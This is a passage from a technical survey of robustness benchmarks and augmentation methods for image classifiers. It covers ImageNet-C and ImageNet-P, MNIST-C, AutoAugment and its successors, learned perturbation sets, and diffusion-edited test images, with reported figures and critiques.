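ImageNet-C treats every perturbed image separately. For a second benchmark, ImageNet-P, Hendrycks and Dietterich turned each validation photograph into a sequence of more than 30 frames that changes a little at a time. In one sequence, the picture slides sideways by one pixel per frame. The ten perturbations are Gaussian noise, shot noise, motion blur, zoom blur, snow, brightness, sliding, rotation, tilt and scaling.

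The score is the share of steps at which the predicted class changes. For m sequences of n frames,

flip probability = (number of changes between neighbouring frames) / (m × (n − 1))

For noise, each noisy frame is made separately from the clean photograph, so the order means nothing and each frame is compared with the clean one instead of the previous one. Suppose a model labels five frames of a dog, the first of them clean, as dog, dog, wolf, dog, dog. Its accuracy is 80%. Compared with the previous frame, the answer changes at two of four steps, a flip probability of 50%. Compared with the clean frame, it differs in one of the four noisy frames, or 25%.

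The prediction of a ResNet-18, a fairly small network from 2015, changed at 15.6% of the steps as a picture was gradually rescaled, or more than four times per sequence. Some of these changes may have corrected wrong predictions.

### What the first tests found

Hendrycks and Dietterich reported these scores, among others, for networks trained only on clean ImageNet images. The last column is each network's flip probability divided by AlexNet's, averaged over the ten perturbations.

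| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE | Mean flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9% | 122.9% | 66.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7% | 103.9% | 72.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% | 58.0% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% | 43.2% |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, clean error almost halved and mCE fell by 23 points, but relative mCE rose slightly. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed and that most of the improvement in mCE came from better accuracy. ResNet-50 lost more accuracy than AlexNet on ten of the 15 perturbations, especially elastic distortion (146% of AlexNet's loss) and JPEG compression (132%), but much less on brightness (62%).

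I would not read too much into "barely changed", though, because it depends on counting lost percentage points.

On Gaussian noise, AlexNet's accuracy fell from 56.5% to 11.4% and ResNet-50's from 76.1% to about 29%. ResNet-50 lost slightly more points but kept 38% of its original accuracy, compared with 20% for AlexNet. Relative mCE is based on points lost, so it penalizes accurate models for having more accuracy to lose.

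Larger and newer designs, such as ResNeXt-101, improved on both measures. The two benchmarks ranked some networks differently. VGG-19 did worse than ResNet-18 on ImageNet-C, but its predictions were steadier on ImageNet-P.

Scores have since improved a great deal. On the benchmark's public leaderboard, as copied by Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, the best training method lowers ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7% to 53.6%. Its clean error is 24.2%, about the same as before, so better accuracy on clean images cannot explain the gain. *DINOv3* (2025) reports an ImageNet-C score of 19.6 for a much larger model, compared with 24.1 for its predecessor (lower is better).

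### MNIST-C, a family for handwritten digits

Mu and Gilmer (2019) built *MNIST-C* for a simpler task, recognising small black-and-white digits. They started with 31 perturbations from earlier work and kept 15, using four criteria. Each perturbation had to lower the accuracy of existing models, leave the digit recognisable, and be something a model could plausibly encounter. The set as a whole had to be broad, without perturbations that looked alike or caused the same failures. To find those that caused the same failures, they trained networks on various combinations of the 31 and compared the results.

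MNIST-C includes modified versions of seven ImageNet-C perturbations: shot noise, impulse noise, frosted glass, motion blur, brightness, fog and spatter. Its other eight perturbations are shearing, scaling, rotation, sliding, a stripe of inverted pixels, dotted lines, zigzags and a filter that leaves only the edges of the strokes. It omits snow, frost, JPEG compression, pixelation, contrast, elastic distortion, defocus blur and zoom blur, among others. The researchers gave each perturbation a single severity, which they tuned until it lowered the networks' accuracy but they could still read the digit themselves.

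Some of these choices are debatable. Mu and Gilmer class the edge filter as a physical modification of the digit, but probably no pen or camera would produce it. They also chose perturbations that reduced the accuracy of 2019 networks, so the family reflects the weaknesses of those networks.

An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 99.22% on clean digits to an average of 91.21% on corrupted ones. Most of the drop came from sliding the digit, which lowered accuracy to 56.33%, and from the edge filter, which lowered it to 67.17%. Shot noise lowered it by less than one point. Networks trained to resist adversarial attacks did worse, averaging 79% to 81%. One of them had learned to treat each pixel as black or white, with a cut-off near half brightness. That works against small attacks, but the network's accuracy on brightened digits was 44.64%, compared with 97.32% for the ordinary network.

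The same network had a relative mCE of 449%, with the ordinary network as the reference. Brightness alone contributed 189 of those points, because it lowered the reference network's accuracy by only 1.9 points and the formula divides by that drop. A relative mCE is best read alongside the results for each corruption.

### Strengths and weaknesses of hand design

When a model fails a hand-built test, the tester knows which operation caused the failure and can often guess why. Hendrycks and Dietterich tried removing noise from images before classifying them, and ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) rose from 76.7% to 82.1%. They attribute this to the noise filter also blurring fine detail in images that had no noise, which a test with noise alone would not have shown.

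Other people can also repeat a hand-built test, provided they use the same images or the same code. The name of a perturbation isn't enough, because Becker and colleagues compared two published versions of "Gaussian blur" and found that their severities did not match. Copies of code can differ too. In YAMLE's version, the frost function stops with an error on images wider than 64 pixels. ImageNet-C's maintainers recommend their ready-made image files partly because the files are the same for everyone.

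A hand-built family covers only the perturbations its designers thought of. Becker and colleagues tested an object detector on 19 ImageNet-C-style perturbations and on 16 simulated failures of real cameras and their electronics. The camera failures included abrupt breakdowns that the usual perturbations represent poorly. Adding more perturbations improves coverage, but nobody can show that the list is complete.

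People set the severities by judgement, so researchers disagree about which ones to use. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) reports results only at severity 5 and calls this standard practice, although the original score averages all five. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out severity 5 because it often hides the object. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) replaces fixed levels with strengths drawn at random from the whole range of visible change, and finds gaps between people and networks that earlier tests missed.

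Developers can also train a model on the perturbations in a fixed public list, which can inflate its score. Mu and Gilmer measured this effect by training their ordinary network further on perturbed digits. When the training included all 31 perturbations, average accuracy on the 15 in the benchmark rose from 91.21% to 97.60%. When they left out whichever perturbation they were about to test, it reached only 92.58%. This smaller gain was uneven, with accuracy rising from 56% to 87% on sliding digits but falling from 91% to 75% on the inverted stripe.

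Training data can overlap with test perturbations by accident. *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019) lists its training operations beside those of ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P so that readers can compare them. Such a comparison is no longer practical for models trained on billions of web images. For *LAION-C* (2025), Li, Klein and colleagues searched one such collection and easily found noisy, blurred, foggy and compressed pictures like those in ImageNet-C. A good score on ImageNet-C may therefore mean only that a model has seen such pictures before.

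They therefore designed six stranger perturbations by hand, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with geometric shapes. They also set the severities more carefully, raising the top level until either people or a standard network did no better than chance. On a common measure of distance between sets of images, the new images were about 70 from the web collection, compared with 40 for ImageNet-C's. These perturbations are more novel but less realistic, since cameras don't produce mosaics.

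## Automatic search over a fixed list of operations

Building a perturbation family involves writing the operations and deciding which ones to combine, how often to apply each one, and how strongly. In a searched family, an algorithm makes these decisions. Most research on these searches aims to train more accurate models. Some aims to improve averaging, and only a little aims to find a model's errors.

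### AutoAugment

In *AutoAugment*, Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2018) searched over 16 operations for altering the images used to train classifiers. Fourteen came from a standard Python image library, including rotation, shearing, sliding, inverting colours and changing contrast or brightness. The other two were Cutout, which blanks out a square, and one that blends two images.

For each step, the algorithm picks one of the 16 operations, one of 11 probabilities of applying it and one of 10 strengths. Two steps in a row make a sub-policy. For example, one that the search found for photographs of house numbers shears the image with probability 0.9 at strength 7, then inverts its colours with probability 0.8. Five sub-policies make a policy, so the number of possible policies is

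(16 × 11 × 10)¹⁰ ≈ 2.9 × 10³²

The search repeats four steps:

1. A small neural network, the controller, outputs the 30 choices that define a policy.
2. A new image classifier trains with that policy, which applies one of the five sub-policies at random to each image. For CIFAR-10, this classifier was small and saw only 4,000 images, 120 times each.
3. The classifier's accuracy on held-out images becomes the controller's reward.
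4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the controller so that policies with high rewards become more likely.

After testing about 15,000 policies, the researchers merged the best five into one and used it to train larger classifiers on all the data. The search took about 5,000 GPU-hours for CIFAR-10 and 15,000 for ImageNet, because every reward required training a classifier from scratch. *Population Based Augmentation* (2019), one of several later attempts to reduce this computation, learns a schedule that changes the policy during training instead of keeping it fixed.

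AutoAugment lowered a wide network's error on CIFAR-10 from 3.1% with Cutout alone to 2.6%, and raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.3% to 77.6%. The ImageNet policy also helped on five other photo datasets. AutoAugment chose operations that suited the data. It often chose colour inversion for house numbers, which are equally readable in white on black or black on white, but almost never for CIFAR-10.

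The researchers also tried 20 entirely random policies, which gave an average error of 3.1%. Their training procedure added Cutout to every policy, and Cutout alone also reached 3.1%, so in this experiment the random policies seem to have added nothing and the search gained half a percentage point. The researchers call the random policies' result an appreciable improvement, which is true compared with the 3.9% error of a network trained without Cutout.

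### RandAugment and TrivialAugment

A year later, *RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019), by much the same team, replaced the search with two settings, N and M. Each training image receives N operations, drawn with equal probability from a list of 14 and all applied at strength M. Users try a few values of N and M on the real task and keep the best.

The main argument for RandAugment over the older AutoAugment was that tuning on a small practice task gives the wrong strength. On CIFAR-10, the best strength rose with the size of the network and the number of training images. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best settings for a narrow network were one operation per image (N = 1) at strength M = 2, but a network five times as wide did best with N = 2 and M = 14. A search that uses a small network and 4,000 images will therefore tend to choose perturbations that are too weak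 for the final model. The difference showed on ImageNet, where EfficientNet-B7, a large network, reached 84.0% accuracy with ordinary augmentation, 84.4% with AutoAugment and 85.0% with RandAugment.

Müller and Hutter (2021), in *TrivialAugment*, removed the remaining settings. Their method draws one operation from the list for each image and a strength from 31 levels, both at random. They compared it with published results for the same networks:

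| Method | Search cost, in training runs | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 40 to 800 | 98.0% | 82.9% | 98.9% | 77.6% |
| RandAugment | 4 to 80 | 98.0% | 83.3% | 99.0% | 77.6% |
| TrivialAugment | 0 | 98.2% | 84.3% | 98.9% | 78.1% |

They also tuned RandAugment on CIFAR-10 by trying all 90 combinations of its settings and then training once more with the best. This took 91 training runs and reached 96.42% accuracy. TrivialAugment reached 96.62% with the same operations and a single run.

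### What the success of random choice implies

These results suggest that once people have written a good list of perturbations, with sensible ranges of strength, an image classifier gains little from a compute-intensive search within it. They don't show that the choice of perturbations is unimportant.

The choice of operations and their ranges still matters. With RandAugment's ranges, TrivialAugment reached 83.5% on CIFAR-100, compared with 83.1% when Müller and Hutter reran RandAugment. Wider ranges, which for example rotate images by up to 135 degrees instead of 30, raised TrivialAugment's accuracy to 84.3%. Widening the ranges by hand therefore gained more than changing the algorithm. Adding poor operations does harm, since random choice applies them as often as any others. When Müller and Hutter added blur, smoothing and two kinds of flip to AutoAugment's list, accuracy on house numbers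 fell from 98.0% to 97.6%.

An operation's value in training depends on what else the training includes, which makes it hard to say which operations belong on the list. In the RandAugment paper, Cubuk and colleagues added each operation to random subsets of the others and measured the change in accuracy on CIFAR-10. Rotation raised accuracy most, by 1.3 points, while posterizing, which reduces the number of brightness levels, lowered it by 0.3. Yet AutoAugment had mostly chosen colour operations for the same dataset. One likely reason is that AutoAugment added its policies to the usual flips and crops, while the RandAugment experiment left these out, so geometric operations had more to contribute.

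The usual benchmark may also hide differences between methods. Christensen, Bench and colleagues (2026), in *Ctrl-A*, adjust the strength of each operation while the model trains. Every five passes through the data, they perturb 1,000 held-out images and compute

R(γ) = (accuracy at strength γ) / (accuracy on unperturbed images)

This training method uses a small robustness test to cap each operation at the strength where R falls to a common target. It lowers or raises the target depending on whether the model is overfitting. In the standard CIFAR-10 set-up, the method scored 97.53% and TrivialAugment 97.60%, a difference within the margin of error. That set-up always adds Cutout, which already prevents much of the overfitting. Without Cutout, and with 500 passes through the data instead of 200, the method reached 98.20% and TrivialAugment 97.89%. Both methods used the same list of operations.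 The adaptation added only about 10% to the training time.

Adjusting the strength to each image can also help. *Sample-aware RandAugment* (Xiao, Yu and Yu, 2025) perturbs an image more strongly when the model is already confident of the correct label. It reached 78.31% on ImageNet with ResNet-50, 0.24 points above the previous best search-free method. The gain is small, and it comes from reacting to the model during training, which a search carried out beforehand cannot do.

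Nearly all of this evidence concerns image classification. TrivialAugment needed tuning before it worked for object detection, and other researchers had to rebuild RandAugment for sound.

These results also don't show that random choice is good enough for a test. Training uses millions of perturbed images, and it doesn't much matter which image gets which perturbation. A test, however, may have to find the one combination that makes a model fail. Wan and Wang's experiment is a reason to expect search to be more useful in testing, since a well-chosen order of tests found more vulnerable questions than starting with the harshest.

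### Greedy policy search for averaging

Search is much cheaper when the perturbations are for test-time augmentation, because the model is already trained and nobody has to train a new one for each candidate. Molchanov and colleagues used this in greedy policy search:

1. Draw about 1,000 candidates, each a short sequence of operations with fixed strengths. For CIFAR there were 1,101, most of them with three operations.
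2. Apply every candidate to the validation images and store the model's predictions.
3. Choose the candidate with the best score.
4. Add whichever candidate most improves the score of the averaged predictions, and repeat until the family is large enough. The same candidate can enter more than once.

With 5,000 validation images, the second step takes about 5.5 million predictions. After that, the search only averages stored numbers. If q is the average prediction of the t − 1 candidates chosen so far and p_s is the prediction under candidate s, the next choice is the s that maximises

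score( ((t − 1) × q + p_s) / t )

The score is the calibrated log-likelihood. The ordinary log-likelihood is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. It punishes confident errors heavily, so a model can score badly just because its probabilities are too extreme. Calibration first rescales the probabilities with a temperature τ:

p_τ(k | x) = p(k | x)^(1/τ) / Σⱼ p(j | x)^(1/τ)

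calibrated log-likelihood = max over τ of (1/n) × Σᵢ log p_τ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where k and j are possible answers and yᵢ is the correct answer for image xᵢ. A temperature above 1 makes the model less confident without changing which answer comes first. Suppose a model always gives 99% to one of two answers and is right 80% of the time. Its log-likelihood is 0.8 × log 0.99 + 0.2 × log 0.01 = −0.93. A temperature of about 3.3 turns the 99% into 80%, and the score rises to −0.50. (For the final results, the researchers fitted the temperature on one half of the test images and computed the score on the other.)

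Strong perturbations distort a model's confidence, and the best temperature for averaging changes with the number of copies. A search based on the ordinary log-likelihood therefore avoids strong perturbations even when rescaling would fix their only fault. A search based on accuracy has a different problem, because accuracy changes only when an answer becomes right or wrong. On 5,000 images, many candidates are therefore separated only by chance differences on a few images.

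Molchanov and colleagues compared the three objectives on CIFAR-100. The table gives the accuracy of the averaged predictions, with 100 random crops and flips for comparison:

| Search objective | VGG | ResNet-110 | Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search, crops and flips | 81.30% | 83.21% | 85.53% |
| Accuracy | 81.17% | 83.01% | 85.71% |
| Log-likelihood | 81.89% | 83.55% | 86.22% |
| Calibrated log-likelihood | 82.21% | 83.54% | 86.44% |

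Searching for accuracy gave the lowest accuracy of the three objectives on every network, and on two networks it did worse than no search.

When the researchers reused a training family for averaging, how it compared with crops and flips depended partly on the number of copies. With five copies per image, the perturbations from VGG's training gave 77.21% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 80.51% for crops and flips and 78.07% for a single unperturbed image. With 100 copies, the training perturbations did better than crops and flips, at 81.72% compared with 81.30%. On CIFAR-10, they still did worse than crops and flips on all three networks, even with 100 copies.

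The researchers searched using only clean images, then tested the averaged predictions on ImageNet-C. With a single central crop, ResNet-50's mean corruption error was 68.7%. Averaging over 20 copies from greedy policy search lowered it to 67.3%, but using only five copies raised it to 69.9%. Averaging over 20 random crops and flips raised it to 70.1%, possibly because ImageNet-C images are already cropped, so cropping them again removes more of the object.

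On the corrupted version of CIFAR-100, a simpler method did about as well as greedy policy search for two of the three networks. It drew operations at random, as RandAugment does, and tuned only their maximum strength. With 100 copies of each image, the wide network's average error was 26.4% with this method and 26.6% with greedy policy search, down from 30.8% for single images. For ResNet-110, greedy policy search was better, at 31.9% compared with 33.3%.

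The searched families transferred well between networks. On CIFAR, a family found for one network and dataset always gave better calibrated log-likelihood than crops and flips on the others, and keeping the same dataset mattered more than keeping the same network. On ImageNet, families found for three smaller networks also worked for the much larger EfficientNet-L2, so it may be enough to search on a small model. The result did depend on how the network was trained. For networks trained only with crops and flips, the search chose perturbations about half as strong and left many more copies unchanged.

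### Searching for errors

A search for test perturbations needs a different objective. With f* again standing for the correct answer, and f_P for a model trained with the family P, the two searches are

for training: choose P so that f_P(x) = f*(x) as often as possible on new, unperturbed inputs

for testing: choose a perturbation t so that f(t(x)) ≠ f*(t(x)), where f*(t(x)) is still known

A search for training augmentations needs no separate check on labels, because an operation that gives many images the wrong label will usually make the trained model worse, and the search will then drop it. In a search for test perturbations, the same operation scores well because it produces more errors. For example, an algorithm that rotates handwritten digits to find errors will soon turn a 6 upside down and count the answer "9" as wrong. Unless something limits the search to valid inputs, it will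 favour perturbations that make the test unfair.

Müller and Hutter point out that two descendants of AutoAugment use opposite rules to choose perturbations. Fast AutoAugment keeps those on which an already trained model stays accurate, as a sign that they preserve the label. Adversarial AutoAugment rewards those that give the lowest accuracy on the training images, and its perturbations get stronger as training goes on. Both methods improve training, but neither rule is suitable for a robustness test by itself. Fast AutoAugment leaves out the perturbations that expose errors, and Adversarial AutoAugment doesn't distinguish a model's mistake from a perturbation that changed the correct label.

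Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Generation Framework with Customizable Distortions for Image Classifier Robustness*, built a search for errors. The user supplies the list of distortions, such as Gaussian noise, blur or a change of brightness. The method divides an image into small squares and measures how much the model's probability for the correct class changes when a distortion is added to each square or removed from it. A reinforcement-learning agent then decides which squares to distort and which to restore. Its reward is

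(drop in the probability of the correct class) / (amount of distortion added)

where the amount is the L2 distance, the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixels. The agent repeats this until the model gives a wrong answer or the steps run out. To make a test with graded severities, it continues until the distortion reaches a set level. Because it can undo earlier choices, it doesn't have to plan many steps ahead, and it needs only the model's output probabilities.

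The researchers compared their images with ImageNet-C at its highest severity. The average L2 distance was 58.8 for their noise and 99.3 for ImageNet-C's, and 25.6 for their blur and 79.8 for ImageNet-C's. All ten classifiers they tested still lost more accuracy on the new images than on ImageNet-C, although the agent had worked only against a ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, images made to fool one of three standard networks left the other two with 9% to 20% accuracy.

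These perturbations consist of ordinary noise and blur, but they are adversarial because their position depends on a model. A camera's noise doesn't concentrate on the parts of a picture that a classifier relies on, so the method is better for finding a model's weaknesses than for predicting how often it will fail in use.

It guards against invalid images only by keeping the distortion small. The researchers say their images look clearer than those in ImageNet-C, but they report no test in which people labelled the images. A small change can still alter the correct answer, as Tramèr and colleagues showed in experiments on handwritten digits, especially if an algorithm places the change where it matters most. For example, a blurred square over a bird's beak might remove the only detail that distinguishes two species.

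### Transformations written by language models

All the methods so far can use only the operations on their lists. AutoAugment may find that shearing followed by inverted colours is useful, but no combination of its 16 operations can simulate raindrops on a lens. Two papers from 2026 instead use a language model to write the code for image transformations. Both are about training, and neither tests the robustness of a finished model.

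In *From Brute Force to Semantic Insight*, Shrestha, Ignatov and Timofte (2026) generated 6,000 programs by randomly combining one to three operations from torchvision, a standard image library. They trained a classifier with each program for one pass through CIFAR-10, and the best reached 61.24% accuracy. They also had OlympicCoder-7B, an open language model for programming, write programs. Before further training, only about 22% of its programs were valid code, and the best reached 57.28%. The researchers then trained the language model on pairs of programs in which the second had scored higher than the first. Over 28 rounds of ten programs each, the average accuracy rose from 43% to 56%, but the best score changed little.

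The second paper, *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search* (Shrestha, Timofte and Ignatov, 2026), added two datasets and a second language model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The researchers again scored each program after one pass through the data. They then retrained classifiers with up to ten of the best programs from each method for 20 passes, and reported the best result:

| Method | Programs tried | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | House numbers |
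|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 1 | 76.56% | 43.42% | 93.45% |
| AutoAugment | 1 | 75.37% | 41.76% | 94.80% |
| RandAugment | 1 | 71.49% | 39.73% | 88.26% |
| TrivialAugment | 1 | 80.37% | 48.10% | 94.74% |
| Random combinations | 6,000 | 81.15% | 50.27% | 93.94% |
| OlympicCoder | 10 | 87.28% | 54.44% | 94.15% |
| OlympicCoder, further trained | 270 | 86.26% | 48.73% | 95.41% |
| Qwen | 10 | 81.40% | 58.25% | 93.57% |
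| Qwen, further trained | 270 | 88.77% | 49.13% | 95.88% |

A language model wrote the best program for every dataset. On CIFAR-100, the best program came from ten attempts, which took about nine minutes of GPU time to score, while the 6,000 random combinations took roughly 94 hours. The language models with further training also required those 94 hours, because they were trained on the 6,000 results.

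The comparison is weaker than it looks in the table. Every figure comes from a single training run. Twenty passes are also far too few for the established methods, which are normally used for 200 or more, and RandAugment ran at its default settings.

The selection of programs is a more serious problem. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a program's score after one training pass had almost no correlation with its result after 20 (−0.02 and 0.02), though on house numbers the correlation was 0.76. Short training favours images that are easy to learn from. On CIFAR-10, no augmentation beat TrivialAugment by 58% to 47% after one pass but lost to it after 20. Choosing the top ten of 6,000 programs by their one-pass scores can therefore select the wrong ones. The untrained language models wrote only ten programs each, so selection could hardly affect their results. Shrestha and colleagues acknowledge that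 they needed to retrain a random sample of the 6,000 for comparison and did not do so.

Image size may also have affected the results. The random combinations all resized images to 64 by 64 pixels. In the first paper, the language model also wrote programs that used other sizes, including 224 and 256, and enlarged images were deliberately included in its training examples. A classifier may do better on a larger copy of a small photograph, but that gain would come from preprocessing rather than a new perturbation.

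These experiments give little sign that language models went beyond the fixed list, although a model that writes code could, for example, write a raindrop effect from scratch. The best program from the untrained model in the first paper combined random cropping, colour changes, flipping and blur, all of which torchvision already provides. In the second paper, the researchers prompted the further-trained models to use common patterns from two earlier programs. They credit free-form code with new combinations and settings, which widens the search, but mostly over familiar operations.

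Robustness testing would also need a different reward, because rewarding accuracy after training does not encourage a language model to produce code that imitates a failing camera or keeps every label correct. A tester could instead ask for code that simulates a specific fault, perhaps one from an expert's list of hazards, and then have people check the results. This would save programming time, but someone would still have to think of the fault or recognise that a suggested one is realistic.

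## Generators that learn realistic image changes

Some image changes are hard to write as code, even though they are easy to photograph. For example, moving a lamp across a room changes the shadows and reflections in ways that depend on the shapes of the objects. A generator can learn such a change from examples, or from the large collections of captioned pictures used to train text-to-image models.

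### Learning a perturbation set from pairs of images

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, start with pairs (x, x̃), where x̃ is a changed version of x, such as the same room under a different light. They train a generator g that takes x and a hidden code z, a list of numbers that determines the change. The learned perturbation set for x contains every image that g can make from a code of limited size:

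S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }

The radius ε of the ball of codes limits how severe the image changes can be. A tester can sample codes from the ball at random for an ordinary test, or search it for the code that most degrades a particular model's performance for an adversarial test.

The generator is part of a conditional variational autoencoder, which has three networks. The encoder sees both images and outputs a probability distribution over codes for the change between them. The prior network sees only x and outputs its own distribution. The generator then receives x and a code drawn from the encoder's distribution, and tries to reproduce x̃. Training maximises

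E[log p(x̃ | z, x)] − KL(q(z | x, x̃) ‖ p(z | x))

where q is the encoder's distribution, p(z | x) is the prior network's, and KL measures how far apart they are. The first term rewards accurate reproduction. The KL term keeps the codes of real changes near the centre of the prior network's distribution, which is also the centre of the ball. (Wong and Kolter measure a code's size from that centre, in units of the distribution's spread.)

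They ask two things of a learned set:

- Necessary subset: the set contains an image within a small distance δ of the real x̃. Without this, a worst-case test could miss changes that really happen.
- Sufficient likelihood: codes drawn at random from the ball give x̃ a high enough probability on average. This matters for random tests and for augmentation.

They prove that training the autoencoder well enough delivers both. Let E be an upper limit on the average squared error with which the generator reproduces x̃, and let r be the radius that contains a share 1 − α of a standard normal distribution over codes. Then some code within the radius ε = B × r + √(K₁ + … + K_k) satisfies

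‖g(z, x) − x̃‖² ≤ E / (1 − α)

where K₁ to K_k limit the KL term in each of the k dimensions of the code, and B depends on them. With α = 5%, the best image in the set is at most about 5% worse than the average reproduction. The bound for a random code is looser, because it has an extra factor that grows exponentially with the K values.

Neither result guarantees that every change in the set is realistic or keeps the image's label. Wong and Kolter point out that a generator's error can be tiny on average and still enormous at one point in the ball, and an adversarial search will look for such points. They also set ε to the size of the largest code in their validation data, which can allow changes that no pair contained. They argue that a set that is too large is generally better for adversarial testing than one that is too small. A set that is too large could just as easily be worse for a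 test that has to be fair.

### Corrupted photographs and changing light

For CIFAR-10, the pairs were clean photographs and copies altered by 12 of the ImageNet-C perturbations at the highest severity, excluding the three kinds of noise. The closest image in the learned set differed from the real corrupted photograph by a mean squared error of 0.005, compared with 0.029 for a random image from the set. Half of the real corruptions had codes within a radius of 3.9, and three-quarters within 10.2.

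| Training images | Clean | The 12 corruptions | Three new corruptions | Worst case, radius 3.9 | Worst case, radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Corrupted photographs | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| Random images from the generator | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
| Worst-case images from the generator | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 66.1% | 55.6% |

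Training on the generator's images worked better than training on the corrupted photographs it had learned from, perhaps because the generator also produces mixtures of corruptions, such as a blend of fog and blur. The worst-case columns favour the last two rows because their training and test images come from the same generator. The three new corruptions give a fairer comparison, although one of them, Gaussian blur, closely resembles the defocus blur in the training set.

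The radius is a poor substitute for graded severities because raising it changes the kind of perturbation as well as the strength. A radius of 5 includes all the defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression but excludes fog, frost and snow.

The lighting experiment used about a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. The task was to label every pixel by material, such as fabric or plastic. A model trained under one fixed light labeled 37.2% of pixels correctly under varied lighting and 14.9% under the worst lighting in the learned set. Training on the real photographs under all the lighting conditions raised these figures to 45.2% and 27.1%. Training on the generator's worst cases gave 41.7% and 35.4%, so it helped more than the real photographs under the worst lighting but less under ordinary changes of light.

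People still choose the kind of change in this method, because they choose the pairs. Photographs of rooms under 25 lights will teach a generator about light and nothing about rain. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the pairs came from a hand-built family, so the generator mostly learned to imitate and blend operations that people had already written. If some pairs change the correct answer, the generator will learn that too. (Viewmaker networks are generators that learn without such pairs.)

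### Tests made by editing photographs with text

A text-to-image diffusion model turns random noise into a picture in many small steps, guided by a description. To edit a real photograph, one can run the process backwards to find noise that would produce it, then forwards with a changed description. This method doesn't need paired images of the same scene with and without the change, and writing a description such as "a dog in the fog" is much easier than writing code that simulates fog.

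Mofayezi and Medghalchi (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness to Text-Guided Corruptions*, wrote the descriptions by hand. They sorted ImageNet's classes into nine groups, such as animals, tools and food, and listed suitable edits for each, so a tool could be turned to metal but an animal could not. They edited 1,000 photographs and tested 24 classifiers. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 73.3% to 60.7% for changes of setting, 58.1% for weather, 55.0% for colour, 50.3% for texture and 40.0% for drawing styles.

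They report no filter for failed edits, so some of these losses may come from invalid images. The colour edits are the most doubtful because they apply to every group. ImageNet has separate classes for red, grey and Arctic foxes, so a recoloured fox may belong to a different class. Some settings, such as the surface of Mars, are also unlikely to come up in real use.

*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) automated the choice of edits. One model writes a caption for a photograph, and a language model changes one thing in it: the subject, another object, the background, an adjective or the medium (for example, from photo to painting). A filter removes the new caption if the changed words are too close in meaning to the correct class or to the words they replaced. A diffusion model then edits the photograph to match the new caption. CLIP, which was trained on captioned images, checks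 that the image has changed in the same direction as the caption and now fits the new caption better than the old one.

The researchers started with 750 photographs from 15 ImageNet classes for which models often rely on the background, and ended with 781 edited images. They don't report how many edits the filters rejected. Accuracy fell by 5.8 points for ResNet-50, from 79.9% to 74.0%, and by 4.2 to 8.0 points for the three other models. Part of the drop may reflect the mix of classes, because some classes produced more usable edits than others and the comparison doesn't correct for that.

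The edits also suggested specific weaknesses. For example, ResNet-50 became much less confident that a picture showed a dog sled when an edit changed the huskies pulling it to another breed.

In Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, the edits have graded strengths. They chose 14 changes, eight of style (such as cartoon or tattoo) and six of weather, and 100 ImageNet classes. For every combination, they trained a small add-on to a diffusion model's parameters θ:

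θ(s) = θ + s × θ_change

Raising s from 0 to 2.5 makes the snow heavier or the cartoon style stronger. The add-on is active only in the last 75% of the steps so that the object keeps its shape. The starting images are generated too, so the test contains no real photographs.

Their filter uses four measures of similarity. Two compare the image with a description of the class, and two compare it with the unchanged version. An image fails if at least two of the four are too low. The researchers generated 420,000 images and kept 192,168, or 46%, partly because they kept a sequence only if its images passed at all six strengths. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 91% on the unchanged images to 72% at the greatest strength, and that of ConvNeXt-B, a newer network, fell from 93% to 79%.

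How the models compared depended on the strength of the change. For the painting style, a standard vision transformer did better than the other networks at low strength and worse at high strength. The lower strengths may often test very little, because people could clearly identify the intended change in only 24% of images at strength 1, compared with 84% at 2.5.

| Test | Who chose the edits | Share kept after filtering | Accuracy of ResNet-50 |
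|---|---|---|---|
| Mofayezi and Medghalchi | People, for each group of classes | No filter reported | 73% to between 40% and 61% |
| LANCE | A language model | Not reported (781 images kept) | 80% to 74% |
| CNS-Bench | People, from a list of 14 | 46% | 91% to 72% |

The falls in accuracy are not comparable, because the tests use different images, and the harshest edits in one have no equivalent in another.

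### Do realistic tests predict real failures?

The best evidence that generators can learn realistic image changes comes from medical images. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro et al., 2026) describes a generator trained on chest X-rays labelled with the scanner and the patient's recorded sex. To make a test image, the generator computes a hidden code for an X-ray, switches the scanner or sex label, and produces a new image from the same code. Reusing the code is meant to preserve the patient's anatomy and therefore the diagnosis. The paper describes no filter for images in which either one changes.

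Researchers trained pneumonia detectors on images from one scanner and measured how performance changed on real images from another. Across 18 detectors, the performance change on generated images had a correlation of 0.93 with the change on real images. The best of five hand-written perturbations, extra sharpness, reached 0.30. When recorded sex changed instead of the scanner, the correlations were 0.85 for generated images and about 0.47 for the best hand-written perturbation.

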